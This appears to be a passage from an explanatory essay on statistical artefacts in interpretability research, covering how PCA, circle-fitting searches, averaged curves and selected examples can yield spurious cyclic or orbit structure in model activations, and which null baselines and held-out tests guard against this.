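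The derivation for the months also explains why PCA finds waves in shifted copies of a list. In a short code demonstration, Konstantin (2012) made a list of 250 numbers from short runs of repeated random values, produced 1,000 copies shifted by random amounts, and applied PCA. The components were sine and cosine waves. The covariance between two positions depends only on how far apart they are, so the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are waves whatever the original list looked like. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives the same connection for physical systems that look the same from every lattice site.

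A random walk in thousands of dimensions produces an arch when its first two principal components are plotted. If the steps are independent, the squared distance between two points on the walk is nearly proportional to the time between them. With time t running from 0 to 1, the kth principal component then follows cos(πkt) and holds about 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first two components hold 61% and 15%, about three quarters in total, so a flat plot can seem to capture most of the data. The arch is a parabola because cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1.

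A parabola is an orbit of a linear action if each point is given an extra coordinate fixed at 1. Adding s to x and 2sx + s² to y moves each point on the curve y = x² to another point on the curve, and two such moves combine into a move of the same kind. A researcher who fitted a generator to the shape alone would therefore find a group in pure noise. Fixing the time parameter in advance reveals the error, because the group moves x by equal amounts in equal times, whereas cos(πt) changes more slowly near both ends.

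The rippled curve of years is closely related to this walk. If a random walk is also pulled back towards the origin by a fixed fraction at each step, the similarity between two moments falls exponentially with the time between them. Karkada and colleagues assumed the same form for years, so the predicted waves are the same for both. The agreement between their predictions and the embeddings therefore establishes how similarity falls with time, but the ripples are not evidence of any further structure.

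The appropriate control is random data with matched smoothness. One measures the average similarity at each separation, then generates points whose coordinates are independent random sequences with those similarities. In 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, the inner products of such points differ from their expected values by only about 2% of a squared length. The random points therefore pass the Gram matrix test almost perfectly, so a pass by real activations shows only that similarity depends on separation. Prediction is a harder test. A matrix fitted to part of a low-dimensional orbit should predict the rest, whereas a matrix fitted to the first half of a random walk predicts the second half little better than guessing that each point resembles the one before.

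Shuffling the labels, the more common control, doesn't address this problem because it destroys all order. Any smooth sequence fits better than its shuffled version, whether or not it has group structure. Shuffling only tests whether the calendar order fits better than other orders.

Not every arch is an artefact, though. A comment on the LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* notes that when a process develops in stages, the second component's turning point tends to fall at the midpoint of development, even if that is far from the midpoint in time. So an arch with an off-centre turning point could contain information that a matched random walk lacks.

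### Directions chosen because they look cyclic

PCA at least chooses its directions without using the labels, but other methods search for directions in which the points rotate. Dyer and Kording give the example of jPCA, a neuroscience method that has found rotations in data that contained none.

With few points, such a search can't fail, because unrelated vectors in a large space are almost equidistant. If seven points are exactly equidistant, then for each of their 360 possible orders around a circle, some plane shows them as a regular heptagon in that order. The plane that puts the days in calendar order is no better than the plane for any scrambled week. A linear probe trained to output the cosine and sine of the day can also fit any order equally well. Even a linear map from only five components, like the one in the weekday interventions, would on average explain five sixths of the variance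 in a random arrangement of seven averages. The evidence in that experiment came from the model's answers, not from the fit.

A first check is the share of variance in the chosen plane. Equidistant points have equal variance in every direction they span, so any plane within that span holds a third of it for seven days and 18% for twelve months. The plane in the invented month example held 44%. The whole search, including every choice, should also be rerun on shuffled labels to show how good a circle it finds when the order is meaningless. Testing the map on new sentences about the same seven days is not enough, because the map was fitted to all seven. Fitting the circle to eleven months and predicting the position of the twelfth tests whether the circle exists apart from the fit.

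### Curves drawn through averages

A spline through averages is smooth even if the activations form separate clusters, as the weekdays seem to.

Averages can also form a path that no single input follows. Suppose that, as a face ages, its activation stays at a "young" point and then jumps to an "old" one, at a different age for each person. The activations for a quarter of the people might have jumped by age 40, and for three quarters by age 60. The average then moves steadily along the line between the two points, although no individual activation lies between them. Researchers can detect this by plotting the individual activations, or by comparing their typical distance from the path with the distance between neighbouring averages.

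A fitted curve can be tested on intermediate values held out of the fit. Weekdays have few natural intermediate values, but dates fall between the points that represent months. Karkada and colleagues retrained their embeddings with each phrase such as "January 1" treated as a single word, and the 365 vectors followed the predicted Lissajous curves, so these embeddings do have points along the arcs between months. A stricter test would fit the curve to the first day of each month and predict the other 353 dates. Accurate predictions would rule out many of the faster motions that agree at the twelve fitted points.

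### Selected examples

Showing the clearest circle among many candidates overstates how common circles are. If the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B were independent, at least one would reach the smallest p-value possible for seven shuffled points (1 in 120) by chance about 20% of the time. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true probability is lower, but a researcher who also chooses among prompts, tokens and pairs of components adds many more chances of a false positive.

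Reasonable exclusions also make a tidy shape more likely. Modell and colleagues removed pale and bright colours, names that didn't obviously refer to a colour, and some other outliers before plotting the colour wheel. When Karkada and colleagues compared maps of the US states, they dropped Gemma's first component because it mainly separated one-token names from two-token names such as "New York". Both groups disclosed these choices. The control is to apply the same selection to the null data and show the results for every layer and concept examined, with and without the exclusions.

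### Baselines that keep everything but the claim

Word embeddings are the natural baseline for claims about language models, since they have no layers that could compute anything. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) used fixed word vectors to repeat well-known experiments in which linear probes predicted places' locations and historical figures' years of death from a language model's activations. Probes on these vectors achieved much of the original performance. Where the language models did better, it was mostly by identifying the right country or century rather than by ordering the places or people within it. Vectors for specific Wikipedia entries, which remove the ambiguity of names, matched Pythia-2.8B on places and Llama-2-7B on years of death.

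Karkada and colleagues explain that such probes work because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line over a limited range. A linear probe can therefore recover the year from the waves that the word counts produce. A claim that a language model has built its own timeline or group should rest on performance beyond what a word embedding achieves.

For images, an untrained network can serve as a similar baseline. Photographs of a turning cup change gradually, so even a network with random weights will usually map them to a closed loop. Only differences between the trained and untrained networks' loops are evidence of learning, such as the trained network's loop being rounder or having the same operator for cups and jugs.

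The best null model keeps everything about the data except the property in question. *Grid-cell firing fields lack local sixfold symmetry* (2026) is a good example from neuroscience. Grid cells are neurons that fire when an animal is at any of several places arranged in a triangular lattice, and the study tested whether each patch of firing also has its own sixfold symmetry. For every cell, it simulated data with circular patches, closely matched numbers of spikes, and the same floor coverage, lattice spacing and estimated patch width. It also simulated patches with a weak sixfold pattern to show what a real effect would look like in data of that quality.

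A test of the orbit claim could follow the same plan. A researcher would simulate activations on an egg-shaped loop and on a true orbit, matching the real activations in number of points, noise and average spacing. If the test can't distinguish the two simulations, its result on the network's activations isn't evidence for or against an orbit.
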